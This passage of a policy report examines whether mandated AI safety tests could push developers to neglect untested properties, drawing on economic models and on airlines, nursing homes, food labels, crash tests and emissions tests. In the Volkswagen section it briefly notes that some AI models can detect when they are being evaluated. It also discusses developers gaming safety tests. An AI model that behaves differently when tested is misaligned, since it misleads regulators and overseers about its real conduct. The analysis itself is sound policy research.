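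A pass-fail result destroys that reputation by hiding which developer is safer. Such a law could still allow the careful developer to publish its 99%, and outside testers could publish comparisons, but customers may treat an official pass as all they need to know. Publishing every score would address this more directly, but it would also give developers more reason to game the test.

Small companies have a different complaint, that evaluations take up a larger share of their revenue. If a required evaluation costs $2 million per model, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it on each evaluation, while a start-up with $10 million spends 20%. Han and colleagues note the concern that heavy regulation favours a few big companies. Over time, this could reduce competition on every property of the models, including aspects of safety that the evaluations don't cover. The usual response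 is to exempt small developers, as California does with its revenue threshold. Exemptions protect new entrants, but their models can still be dangerous and would go without the required test. Public funding for the evaluations would avoid that tradeoff, though someone would have to decide who qualifies.

### Floors at different points in the AI supply chain

In the economic models so far, each company makes its whole product. But many AI products pass through two companies, a developer that trains a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. A regulator has to decide which of them the safety floor should apply to.

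*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a badly placed floor can make the final product less safe. In its model, a developer and a specialist first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then builds in some safety, and the specialist can add more but can't remove any. In the simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no law and an equal split, each company adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.5, and each earns a profit of 3/16.

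A law then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to ensure a final safety level of 0.49, which is below what the market already provides. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 however little safety it starts with. The specialist will accept more of the work, or a smaller share of the revenue, as long as it doesn't lose money. When the two choose the split that maximises their joint profit, the developer takes about 88% of the revenue, the specialist makes no profit, and final safety falls to 0.49.

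| Rule | Safety the developer builds in | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The same formulas allow drops larger than 0.01. If the revenue split stays equal, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the developer to build in no safety and the specialist to do just enough to comply. A floor of 0.38 would cut final safety by almost a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, and a floor above 0.5 can't push safety below its original level. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with this kind of cost function, some weak floor on the specialist alone will backfire whenever the two companies share the revenue.

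Floors on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without a law. An informal promise wouldn't have achieved this, because once the developer had built in 0.5, the specialist would earn most by stopping at 0.75, and the developer's profit would be 0.125, less than it started with. The law makes the promise credible, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation, although they also have other motives, such as keeping out competitors.

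A second version of the model adds performance, which the law doesn't regulate. Well-placed safety floors on both companies can raise safety and performance together. The results depend on a cost term that plays the same role as k in the earlier worked example. When safety work makes performance work cheaper, both companies go beyond the safety floor. When it makes performance work more expensive, they invest less in performance, which is a form of displacement where the unregulated property is commercial. In some of these cases, one company handles safety and the other handles performance.

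The American state laws place their main duties on the developers of the largest models, so they don't match the case in which regulation backfires. The economic model assumes that customers pay for safety and that specialists never weaken it. But a specialist's further training can weaken an AI model's safeguards, which is another reason to place some duties on specialists.

### Competition among the companies that use a model

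*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which the backfiring result does not appear. One provider supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agencies want a safer model. They can collect data and train it further themselves, or pay the provider higher fees for a model that is safer to begin with.

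In this model, a minimum safety level for the agencies' products never reduces anyone's investment in safety. If the agencies already exceed the minimum, nothing changes. Otherwise, they invest enough to meet it, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A minimum for the provider's own model also never reduces total investment in safety.

Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues to their simplified costs and their lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. The timing of payments probably matters as well. Laufer's companies divide the revenue before anyone invests, so the developer can cut its safety work and keep its share. Tsoy's provider invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards. If it does less safety work, the agencies have to spend more to comply, so the model is worth less to them and they pay a lower fee. A regulator worried that a safety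 floor could backfire would therefore want to know whether real contracts fix payments before or after the safety work.

Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, since each wants an advantage over the others. The provider may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit that its work brings to all of them. Fiercer competition does not always help, because it also reduces the agencies' profits and therefore the return on safety work.

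Strict floors reduce profits too, and a very strict one could lead agencies to stop using the model or drive the provider out of the market. The paper assumes perfect enforcement and deals with everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. It is of little use for understanding rivalry between the largest developers because its main economic model contains only one provider. An appendix sketches a market with several providers and suggests that only their fees would change, but it assumes customers can't easily switch between them.

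### What the models leave out of safety

Laufer and colleagues combine every kind of harm into a single safety score, which the regulator can observe exactly. In the race model of Han and colleagues, a developer is either safe or unsafe. Neither model has an equivalent of a required test that covers weapons questions but omits sycophancy. Raising the regulated score makes the product safer by definition, so developers cannot game the score or neglect harms it leaves out.

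Tsoy comes closer in another appendix, which allows for several safety properties, each with its own investment. But the model treats the costs of these properties as separate. This is equivalent to setting k to zero in the earlier worked example, so a floor on weapons refusals could neither increase nor reduce sycophancy. When there are several properties, the result that a floor never reduces safety investment therefore depends on an assumption that rules out displacement.

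## Statistical studies of quality measures in other markets

Researchers can test whether a uniform rule draws effort away from what it doesn't cover if they can compare firms that face the rule with similar firms that don't. Economists have looked for such comparisons among US airlines whose fares the government set, nursing homes that had to publish quality scores, and foods that had to carry nutrition labels. None of this work concerns AI, and none of these rules works quite like a safety test.

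### Airlines that could not cut fares

From 1938 until deregulation in 1978, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. It rejected most discounts and kept fares on many routes well above cost, by between 20% and nearly 100% according to one estimate for 1968. Yet the airlines earned only ordinary profits. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) describes how airlines that couldn't undercut one another spent the extra money competing on seat spacing, meals, newer aircraft and, above all, the number of flights.

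*Economic regulation of domestic air transport* (Douglas and Miller, 1974) gives the standard explanation. When fares and rivals' timetables stay the same, an airline that adds a flight takes most of its new passengers from other airlines. Each airline therefore has a reason to add flights, but when they all do, they carry about the same number of people in emptier planes.

In a made-up example, a flight with 100 seats costs $6,000 to run, and 600 people a day will fly the route whether the fare is $80 or $100. At $80, a flight breaks even when it is 75% full, so the route can support eight flights a day. If the regulator raises the fare to $100, those eight flights make a joint profit of $12,000 a day, and the airlines compete for it by adding flights. At ten flights a day, the planes are 60% full and the airlines only break even.

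The Board ran into this problem repeatedly. When it raised fares to restore profits, airlines added flights and their costs went up instead. By the early 1970s the average plane was less than half full. On flights within California, which the Board did not control, airlines filled more than 71% of their seats between 1960 and 1965, over 15 percentage points above the average for the large national airlines on regulated routes. Part of that gap may come from route length, because planes on longer regulated routes flew emptier and California's routes were fairly short.

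Passengers got more departures to choose from and a better chance of an empty seat beside them for their money. But Douglas and Miller estimated that, on all routes except relatively short ones with a single airline, planes flew emptier than passengers' time savings could justify. The Board tried to limit some of the extras, such as first-class and sleeper seats, but it had no legal power to limit schedules, which were the airlines' most expensive form of competition.

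The airline evidence applies only in part to AI, because a safety test raises costs instead of leaving firms a margin to spend on competing. If a new safety check added $600 to the cost of each flight in the example and the fare stayed at $80, a flight would need an average of 82.5 passengers to break even, up from 75, and the route would support fewer flights. The evidence therefore supports only the narrow claim that firms compete on qualities that they can still vary and that customers notice. It doesn't suggest that developers would spend more in total on untested properties after a safety test became law.

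The evidence also shows no sign that airline safety was neglected. A separate agency regulated safety throughout, and Borenstein and Rose report little evidence that controls on fares and routes significantly affected it.

The estimated effect of airline deregulation on prices also depends on the comparison used. After inflation, the average price of flying a mile fell by 2.1% a year in the decade before deregulation and by 2.0% a year in the decade after it, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that deregulation had no effect on prices. Borenstein and Rose also compare actual fares with those the Board's last formula would have produced, and find that actual fares were about 26% lower in 2011. But the formula assumes that planes are 55% full, and by then they were 83% full. Adjusting the formula for fuller planes eliminates the entire saving, though deregulation may be partly why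 planes were fuller.

### Report cards for nursing homes

Nursing homes provide closer evidence, because the government measured only some kinds of quality there. In April 2002 the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid began publishing standard quality scores for every nursing home in six pilot states, and it extended the scheme nationwide that November. The scores covered ten measures, such as the share of residents in pain, and had no pass mark.

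In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that nursing homes improved on the reported measures and got worse on unreported ones. Lu found no evidence that they had cut staff or other resources devoted to quality, so they seem to have moved existing effort from unreported kinds of care to reported ones. The multitask model predicts this shift when tasks compete for the same resources.

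*How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, a companion paper by the same economist, Lu, applies a similar method to 5,434 nursing homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002. Inspectors check about 190 aspects of a home and issue a citation for each one that falls below a minimum standard. The published scores did not cover most of these aspects. Lu compared the change in citations in the pilot states after April with the change in other states over the same months. For example, if citations rose by 0.7 per inspection in the pilot states and fell by 0.5 elsewhere (invented figures), the estimated effect would be an increase of 1.2 per inspection.

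The actual estimate was also about 1.2 extra citations per inspection. Homes received more citations for residents' quality of life and for administration. Most of the published scores covered clinical care, but citations for the unreported aspects of that care hardly changed. Lu suggests that work on the published scores improved some of this unreported care but took staff time away from the rest, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

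Two of the five published scores in the paper improved by a statistically significant amount. The share of residents with bladder and bowel problems fell by about one percentage point from an average of 4.6%, a large drop. The share who needed help with daily activities hardly changed, perhaps because even excellent care can't restore some residents' ability to dress or wash.

Nonprofit homes responded much as for-profit ones did, so a charitable mission did not protect the unreported kinds of care. Lu does not conclude that residents were worse off overall. If the published measures mattered most to residents' health, shifting effort towards those measures may have been a good use of limited staff. The estimates cover only six pilot states and at most six months after the scores appeared. Inspectors in those states may have become stricter once nursing homes were in the news, which would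 have raised citations even if care had not changed.

### Why the nursing-home studies disagree

In 2009 the physician and economist Rachel Werner and her colleagues published a study of short-stay patients who had come from hospital to 13,683 nursing homes between 1999 and 2005. On average, care improved on both reported and unreported measures after the homes' scores appeared. The unreported measures improved most in homes that scored well or had raised their scores a lot, and stayed the same or got worse in low-scoring homes.

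*Does Information Matter?* (Grabowski and Town, 2011) used data from the same years and staggered start as Lu. It found that the scores generally had no relation to changes in the quality of care or in families' choice of home. But homes that faced more competition improved more than those that faced less.

| Study | Comparison | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu | Pilot and other states, January to September 2002 | Published scores and inspectors' citations | Some scores improved; citations rose outside clinical care |
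| Werner and colleagues | Before and after the scores, 1999 to 2005 | Reported and unreported clinical care for short-stay patients | Both improved on average; unreported care stagnated or fell in low-scoring homes |
| Grabowski and Town | Pilot and other states, and more and less competitive areas, 1999 to 2005 | Quality of care and demand | Little average effect; more improvement under competition |

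Lu's and Werner's findings conflict less than their headline results suggest. Werner's team studied clinical care, and Lu also found no decline in unreported clinical care. Lu did find declines in quality of life and administration, which Werner's team did not study. Both results are consistent with the idea that work on a measured property improves similar properties and takes effort away from less similar ones.

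The length of the study period may also matter, because a nursing home that has to improve its scores within a few months can do little except reassign its staff, but over several years it can train people and change its routines. But Werner's longer period also makes it harder to say what caused the improvement, because once every state had the scores there was no obvious comparison group, and care might have been improving anyway.

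Very small nursing homes offer one way around this problem. The government published scores only for homes with more than about 20 to 30 patient assessments, according to Konetzka's (2012) summary of the research. Another study, *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care*, uses small homes in its design. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality*, a later summary of the literature, reports that some measures of short-stay care improved especially in homes that had to report. This strengthens the case that publication improved reported care, but it doesn't show what happened to care that wasn't reported.

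Lu's disagreement with Grabowski and Town is harder to explain. Lu found that families' choices became sensitive to the published scores, while Grabowski and Town found no general effect on demand. Konetzka's summary falls in between. It reports no discernible effect on market share among long-stay residents, and a small effect of pain-control scores among short-stay patients. If few families acted on the scores, most homes had little reason to change anything, and there would have been little displacement to find. The null result would then reflect a weak incentive, and a stronger one could still cause displacement.

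### Homes that improved for the inspection

The inspections resemble a mandated safety test more than the report cards do, because they are compulsory and have minimum standards. A home that falls short can be fined, and one with very poor care can lose its public funding. About 80% of homes received at least one citation in 2019.

*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) examines how nursing homes behave around inspections, using daily payroll and patient records from more than 15,000 homes. It compares each home's records near an inspection with that home's records from 30 to 100 days before or after, adjusting for day of the week and season. Inspection dates are spread fairly evenly over the year, so other events are unlikely to explain a pattern that appears at thousands of homes on different dates.

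On the peak day, usually the day before the inspection ended, nurses worked 8% more hours than normal and total staff hours rose by about 6%. Homes admitted 9% fewer new patients. They also sent 4% more patients away temporarily, mostly to hospitals. Both changes left more staff for each remaining patient. The day after the inspection, staffing and admissions returned to normal. Vaccination rates, which had also risen, fell back within about two weeks.

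Nursing home inspections are meant to be unannounced, but they come about once a year, so homes can often guess when one is due. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) found that homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches. Patient survival follows the same pattern, which suggests that the reduced effort affects patients. Residents did get better care while the inspectors were there, but the inspection score overstated the care they received during the rest of the year.

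Ratings based on these inspections still contained useful information. Chen and Dillender estimated that going to a home with an above-median rating cut a patient's chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. Because healthier patients may choose better-rated homes, they did not simply compare death rates. Patients tend to go to a home near where they live, so Chen and Dillender compared those who lived closer to a highly rated home with those who lived closer to a poorly rated one. However, the ratings explained only about 10% of the variation in homes' effects on mortality.

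The study also followed homes that had received one of 14 kinds of citation. Some citations led to lasting improvement in the area concerned, but those with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had little effect. The study found only limited evidence that a citation changed care in other areas. This counts somewhat against the fear that enforcing one standard leads firms to neglect everything else, although the study could only look at kinds of care that appear in the records.

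### Nutrition labels and taste

The US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required packaged foods to carry a standard nutrition label starting in May 1994. Supporters hoped that companies would compete to make healthier food once shoppers could compare products. In 2012 the marketing researchers Christine Moorman, Rosellina Ferraro and Joel Huber reported that the average nutritional quality of brands, the property that the rule measured, had instead fallen relative to products that the law did not cover.

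According to Moorman, quoted in Medical Xpress (2012), shoppers care more about taste than nutrition and tend to assume that healthy food tastes worse, so companies had a reason to compete on taste even if that made their food less nutritious. Most products had carried no nutrition label before the law, so shoppers couldn't see that a brand had become less healthy and noticed only that it tasted good.

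This explanation is plausible, but Moorman presents it as what the researchers believe. In the same years, Americans were eating more added fat and sugar, and calories from snacks doubled. A comparison with foods the law didn't cover removes the effect of changing tastes only if tastes changed in the same way for both groups of foods.

The result fits poorly with the simple version of the multitask model, in which measuring a property leads firms to do more of it. That prediction depends on customers rewarding a better score. If they take a good nutrition score to mean poor taste, publishing it can have the opposite effect. Similarly, a business customer who sees that an AI assistant refuses 99% of dangerous requests may assume that it also refuses too many harmless ones, and choose a rival that scores 90%.

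The same law may also have helped large companies at the expense of small ones. INFORMS's *Study Finds New Nutrition Labels Inadvertently Hurt Competition in Food Industry* (2005) describes research by Moorman and colleagues at Duke University, who compared grocery sales before and after the labels appeared. A higher percentage of companies with low market share left their food categories after May 1994, and market leaders gained an advantage in distribution. Other changes in the grocery business could have contributed to both trends.

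### When untested properties get worse

A required test's effect on untested properties seems to depend most on how similar they are to the tested ones. In nursing homes, unreported clinical care held up or improved, while quality of life and administration got worse. If the same applies to AI, a required test on biological weapons should help more with refusing chemical weapons requests than with reducing sycophancy. However, this assumes that properties that look similar to us also respond to the same training, which can't be tested with nursing home data.

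Spare capacity probably matters too. Werner's high-scoring homes may have had enough staff and good management to improve everything at once, while the low-scoring ones may have had to take time from other work. Chen and Dillender found that homes in areas with more available nurses increased their staffing more for inspections. Similarly, a large AI developer might meet a new requirement by hiring, and a smaller one by reassigning the only two people who work on sycophancy. The average across developers could then look reassuring while the smaller developers' models got worse.

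Grabowski and Town found that quality improved more where nursing homes faced more competitors, but Chen and Dillender found that homes in competitive areas also made larger temporary increases in staffing during inspections. More competition gives firms more reason to get a good score, whether through lasting improvement or a brief effort during the inspection.

When firms can no longer compete on one feature, they compete on others that customers notice. Airlines competed on the number of flights, and food companies competed on taste. For AI developers, the equivalent would be making their assistants more flattering.

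Managers also have to believe in the measure. In a 2004 survey, 80% of the nursing-home administrators who replied had looked at their first report card, but what they did next depended on whether they thought the scores were valid. Fewer than half of those contacted replied, and those who did may have been more interested in the scores than the rest.

### Publishing a score or setting a pass mark

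The nursing-home scores and food labels were disclosure rules that gave the public comparable information and left customers to reward good results. The nursing-home inspections also set minimum standards and imposed penalties. No study here directly compares disclosure with enforced minimum standards in the same market, so any contrast between them is partly inference.

A disclosure rule works only if someone acts on the information, though that person need not be a customer. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, a study of British ambulance targets, describes a controlled experiment with hospitals in Wisconsin. Researchers publicised a report on one set of hospitals, gave a second set their results privately, and gave a third set no report. The hospitals whose results were public made significantly greater efforts to improve than the other two sets. This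 suggests that managers responded to the publicity and not only to learning where they were failing.

Disclosure also allows the measured property to get worse, as happened with food. A pass mark stops it from falling below a set level, at least during the test. But improving only for the test does more damage to a pass mark than to a ranking. Suppose three nursing homes normally provide care worth 60, 70 and 80 points, and the pass mark is 75. If each adds 10 points during the inspection, they score 70, 80 and 90. The ranking is still correct, but the middle home passes even though its normal care is below the standard.

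A ranking of nursing homes by score stays accurate only if the homes inflate their scores by similar amounts. If the weakest home inflates its score by 25 points, from 60 to 85, it overtakes the middle one. Chen and Dillender found that homes with lower earlier ratings increased their staffing more, and that ratings predicted mortality better among homes whose staffing changed less. The ranking became less accurate but was still informative. A regulator that reports only whether an AI model passed would lose the information left in the ranking.

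Firms can also inflate a published score in other ways. Lu (2023) warned in US Senate testimony that healthcare providers may choose patients who will improve their scores, although her nonprofit study had found no significant change in the health of nursing-home residents after the 2002 scores were published. Providers may also misreport their results. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of nursing-home ratings, found no direct evidence of this but considered it a strong possibility. Misreporting matters for AI because most current laws rely on developers to report their own results.

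The format of publication can matter as much as the decision to publish. The government published inspectors' citations before 2002, but families found them hard to compare, so it created the standard scores. Because these scores were easy to compare, homes concentrated on the scored measures. In 2008 the government added a five-star rating that, according to Lu's testimony, relies heavily on inspection citations, so aspects of care missing from the original scores began to count as well. The reports that California requires from AI developers are closer to the old citations, because each developer chooses its own tests and the results are hard to compare. They should therefore cause less displacement than a common score would, but they also give developers less incentive to improve.

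## Product tests that manufacturers designed around

The nursing-home and food-label studies estimate average effects across many firms, but they seldom show what a particular firm changed to get a better score. Those changes are easier to see in manufactured products, because engineers can crash a car from the other side or measure its exhaust on the road. Crash ratings, vehicle emissions tests and the US tar test for cigarettes are among the best-documented cases. They are well known partly because something went wrong, and tests that cause no trouble attract less attention. Other gaming may never have been discovered. These cases therefore show that manufacturers sometimes design around a uniform test and how they do it, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

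### Crash tests on the driver's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a US non-profit funded by car insurers. Its tests are uniform but not mandated. It crashes every model in the same way and rates it good, acceptable, marginal or poor, but manufacturers can still legally sell a car rated poor.

Manufacturers compete for these ratings. WardsAuto (2026) reports that dealers in past surveys suggested good safety ratings can increase sales. When IIHS began side-impact tests in 2003, only about one in five vehicles earned a good rating. Nearly all current designs earn one in that original test, which IIHS attributes largely to manufacturers designing vehicles with its tests in mind. In this market, publishing graded scores led companies to compete on the property being tested.

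The frontal tests began in 1995 with a "moderate overlap" crash, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier on the driver's side. Almost every model eventually earned a good rating, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. One reason was that a car's main crush zones are in the middle half of its front. If only a corner of the car hits a tree, the force largely misses those zones and can drive the front wheel back into the footwell.

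In 2012 IIHS added a "small overlap" test to cover such crashes. The car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with 25% of its width, again on the driver's side. At first about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. The most common change was a stronger occupant compartment. Many manufacturers also lengthened the side airbags.

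These changes seem to have protected drivers in real crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compares driver death rates in police-reported frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver characteristics. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The effect in small-overlap crashes alone is probably larger, but federal data don't identify those crashes. IIHS was evaluating its own test, and drivers who choose highly rated cars may be more careful in ways the adjustments miss.

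### What happened on the passenger's side

At first, the IIHS small-overlap test measured protection for the driver but not the front passenger, because every car has a driver while the passenger seat is often empty. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that when engineers crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger's side, only one would have earned a good rating there.

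| Vehicle | Provisional passenger-side rating | Structure compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; door-hinge pillar torn off |
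| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; door opened |

Intrusion is how far the car's structure is pushed into the space where people sit. The engineers removed the bumper covers and could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue were built differently on each side. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably used a stronger material or a few extra millimetres of metal on the driver's side only. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, but the car got a lower rating because the driver dummy's head slid between the two front airbags.

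No car is perfectly symmetrical. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals, for instance, also brace the driver's footwell. This may explain small differences like the CR-V's, but is unlikely to explain one of 13 inches. IIHS also ran the older moderate-overlap test on the RAV4's passenger side, and it did about as well as on the driver's side. IIHS's explanation is that many models are sold worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run moderate-overlap tests on the right-hand side. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test, so manufacturers had less reason to strengthen both sides against that kind of crash.

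A government study also suggests that the imbalance was specific to certain crashes. In *NHTSA Oblique Crash Test Results*, Saunders, Parent and Ames drove a heavy moving barrier at an angle into the left and right front corners of three models. The structural damage was similar in size on both sides, even in the CX-5.

This case is closer to neglect than to gaming, because the driver-side ratings reflected real protection. But neglect would require passenger protection to have gotten worse, and no one has shown that it did. The New York Times' *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show* (2016) reports that the RAV4 earned a poor driver-side rating in 2013 and a good one for 2015, and that Toyota did not make the same improvements on the passenger's side. The driver-side improvements did not spill over to the passenger, who was probably about as safe as before.

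Leaving the passenger's side for later may have been sensible. Some manufacturers had told IIHS that they could fix more models sooner by strengthening only the driver's side, and IIHS had encouraged this. With limited engineering time, strengthening both sides of one model could have meant leaving the drivers of another unprotected. But the delay left front passengers less protected than drivers, and more than 1,600 front passengers died in US frontal crashes of all kinds in 2014.

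Vehicles designed from scratch had less need for such a compromise. Meier's *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test* reports that the Tucson was the newest design of the seven, and that its predecessor had earned a poor small-overlap rating. Toyota told reporters that it was strengthening both sides of vehicles built on its new platforms, starting with the 2016 Prius. If AI developers work similarly, quick fixes to an existing model before a test deadline may produce less spillover than changes to how they train the next one.

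### How quickly designs changed

In 2017 IIHS began rating the passenger's side too, and required a good or acceptable result for its highest award for 2018, Top Safety Pick+. *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings in new passenger-side* (IIHS, 2017) reports that none of the first 13 cars tested had a poor or marginal structure, and that the main remaining problem was airbags that did not reliably protect the passenger's head. Manufacturers had known for more than a year that the test might be coming, and IIHS thought some had improved their passenger airbags in response.

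The following April, FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018) reported good passenger-side ratings for five of seven small SUVs. The earlier vehicles were midsize cars, so comparing the two groups exaggerates or understates the improvement by an unknown amount. By 2023, virtually every vehicle that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

A similar gap had opened between the front and back seats. The original moderate-overlap test used only a driver dummy, and manufacturers fitted better airbags and seat belts mainly in the front. IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* reports that, in vehicles from model year 2007 onwards, the risk of a fatal injury is 46% higher for belted people in the back than in the front. The gap opened because the front seat had become safer, not because the back seat had become more dangerous.

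In 2022 IIHS added a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old, behind the driver. Only four of the first 13 midsize SUVs in the revised test were rated good, and six were rated poor. Two years after the change, about 60% of the 2025 models tested were rated good or acceptable (IIHS, 2025). Some fixes were fairly small. The redesigned Nissan Kicks was rated poor at first, then good after Nissan changed its rear seat belts in June 2026 (IIHS, 2026). Minivans have been slower to improve, although families buy them to carry children in the back.

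The revised test was also flawed, because its first scoring rules gave cars an undeserved advantage if the rear shoulder belt sat high on the dummy's chest. IIHS corrected this with a new formula that combined belt position and chest compression, which raised the ratings of five vehicles and lowered those of eight (IIHS, 2024). IIHS had known the first version was crude but launched it anyway so that manufacturers would start improving back seats a year earlier.

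### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

In the crash tests, a good score meant that the driver was better protected. Volkswagen's diesel cars, however, passed US emissions tests without being clean on the road. The tests measured nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that irritate the lungs, while the car ran on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds.

Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests by monitoring the steering, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. During a test, for example, the car's wheels turn on rollers but nobody moves the steering wheel. When the readings matched a test, the car ran its emissions controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

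The deception let Volkswagen avoid a tradeoff between controlling emissions and keeping its cars cheap and convenient to run. Some of its cars caught nitrogen oxides in a trap, which the engine had to clean regularly by burning extra fuel. Others sprayed a urea solution into the exhaust, and drivers would have had to refill it more often if the system had always worked fully. Running the controls all the time also put more strain on parts of the exhaust system. Customers would have noticed the extra fuel bills, refills and repairs, but not the reduction in nitrogen oxides.

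The evidence came from a study meant to show European regulators that diesel cars built for the stricter US limits were clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had met the standard in a California laboratory.

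Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much on the road. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to US regulators that it had used a "defeat device", which US law prohibits. It later said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

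This was purely gaming, because the software improved the test result without making the car any cleaner on the road. The test measured the right gas, but always in conditions that the software could detect, so the engineers didn't need to find a gap in what it measured. Some AI models can similarly detect when they are being evaluated.

### Lawful tuning to the European fuel test

European carmakers found mostly legal ways to improve their fuel figures. Until 2017, new models took a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle, which lasted about 20 minutes. Acceleration was gentle (at one point the car took 26 seconds to go from rest to 50 km/h), and the air conditioning stayed off. The test produced official figures for fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions, which are roughly proportional to the fuel burned.

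The rules for testing fuel consumption left manufacturers a lot of choices that could slightly lower a car's official figure. Before the laboratory test, manufacturers let the car roll to a stop on a track to measure its air and tyre resistance, which the laboratory rollers then reproduced. A manufacturer could choose a smooth track and tyres that rolled easily. It could also start the laboratory test with a full battery, so that the engine did less work to charge it, and declare a result up to 4% lower than the one it had measured.

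Manufacturers also tuned the car itself to the test. The test car stood still for almost a quarter of the time, so a system that switches off the engine at a standstill scored very well. It also saves fuel in city traffic, but hardly any on a motorway. This is a less clear case of gaming, because drivers did save fuel, though less than the official figure suggested.

According to the ICCT, the average gap between official and real fuel use for new European cars grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 42% in 2015. At 42%, a car with an official figure of 5 litres per 100 km used about 7.1 in practice. Over this period, the EU introduced binding carbon dioxide targets for manufacturers, and many countries linked car taxes to the official figures, so a low figure became more valuable.

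The gap would have grown somewhat even without any tuning. If air conditioning and lights use half a litre per 100 km (an invented figure), they add 7% to the fuel consumption of a car that officially uses 7 litres and 10% to that of a car that uses 5. This effect is small compared with the increase the ICCT measured.

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, found an even larger gap, averaging more than 50% for 2014 models. They used data on fuel purchases in the Netherlands, whereas the ICCT combined several countries and sources, which may explain some of the difference. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65% of the improvement in official fuel economy since the carbon policies began was false. The policies did make cars more efficient, but by much less than the official figures suggested.

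The line between lawful tuning and cheating was not always clear. Several manufacturers programmed diesel cars to reduce their control of nitrogen oxides in cold or hot weather, and argued that this protected the engine. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that Volkswagen software that kept the controls fully effective only between 15 and 33 °C was a defeat device. The laboratory test took place within that range, at between 20 and 30 °C, but European roads were usually colder in winter.

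In September 2017, Europe began replacing the driving cycle with a longer, faster test that has tighter rules on preparing the car. The ICCT later found that the gap for new cars in Germany had fallen to about 8% in 2018 but had grown again to about 14% by 2022.

### Who gained from the false fuel figures

Reynaert and Sallee argue that car buyers probably gained from the gaming, even though they paid for fuel economy that they didn't get. Gaming cost manufacturers less than real improvements would have, and some of that saving reached buyers as lower prices. In the simulations, the benefit of lower prices outweighed the harm from being misled about fuel use under a wide range of assumptions.

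An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that meeting the carbon target honestly would add €1,000 to the cost of a car and save its owner €600 in fuel, while gaming the test would add only €100. If the manufacturer games the test and passes the whole €900 saving on to the buyer, the buyer pays €600 more for fuel but is still €300 better off. If it passes on half, the buyer is €150 worse off. Buyers who would have chosen a different car if they had known its real fuel use may lose more.

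The cost of the extra carbon dioxide falls on everyone else. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that the gap between apparent and actual emission cuts caused $1.2 billion of damage a year between 2010 and 2014, assuming the Dutch pattern held across Europe and each ton did $40 of damage.

The same could happen with AI. A developer that games a test of whether its model refuses to help with weapons may be able to offer a cheaper model that also refuses fewer harmless requests, and its customers would have little reason to complain even if they knew about the gaming.

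### The machine that measured tar

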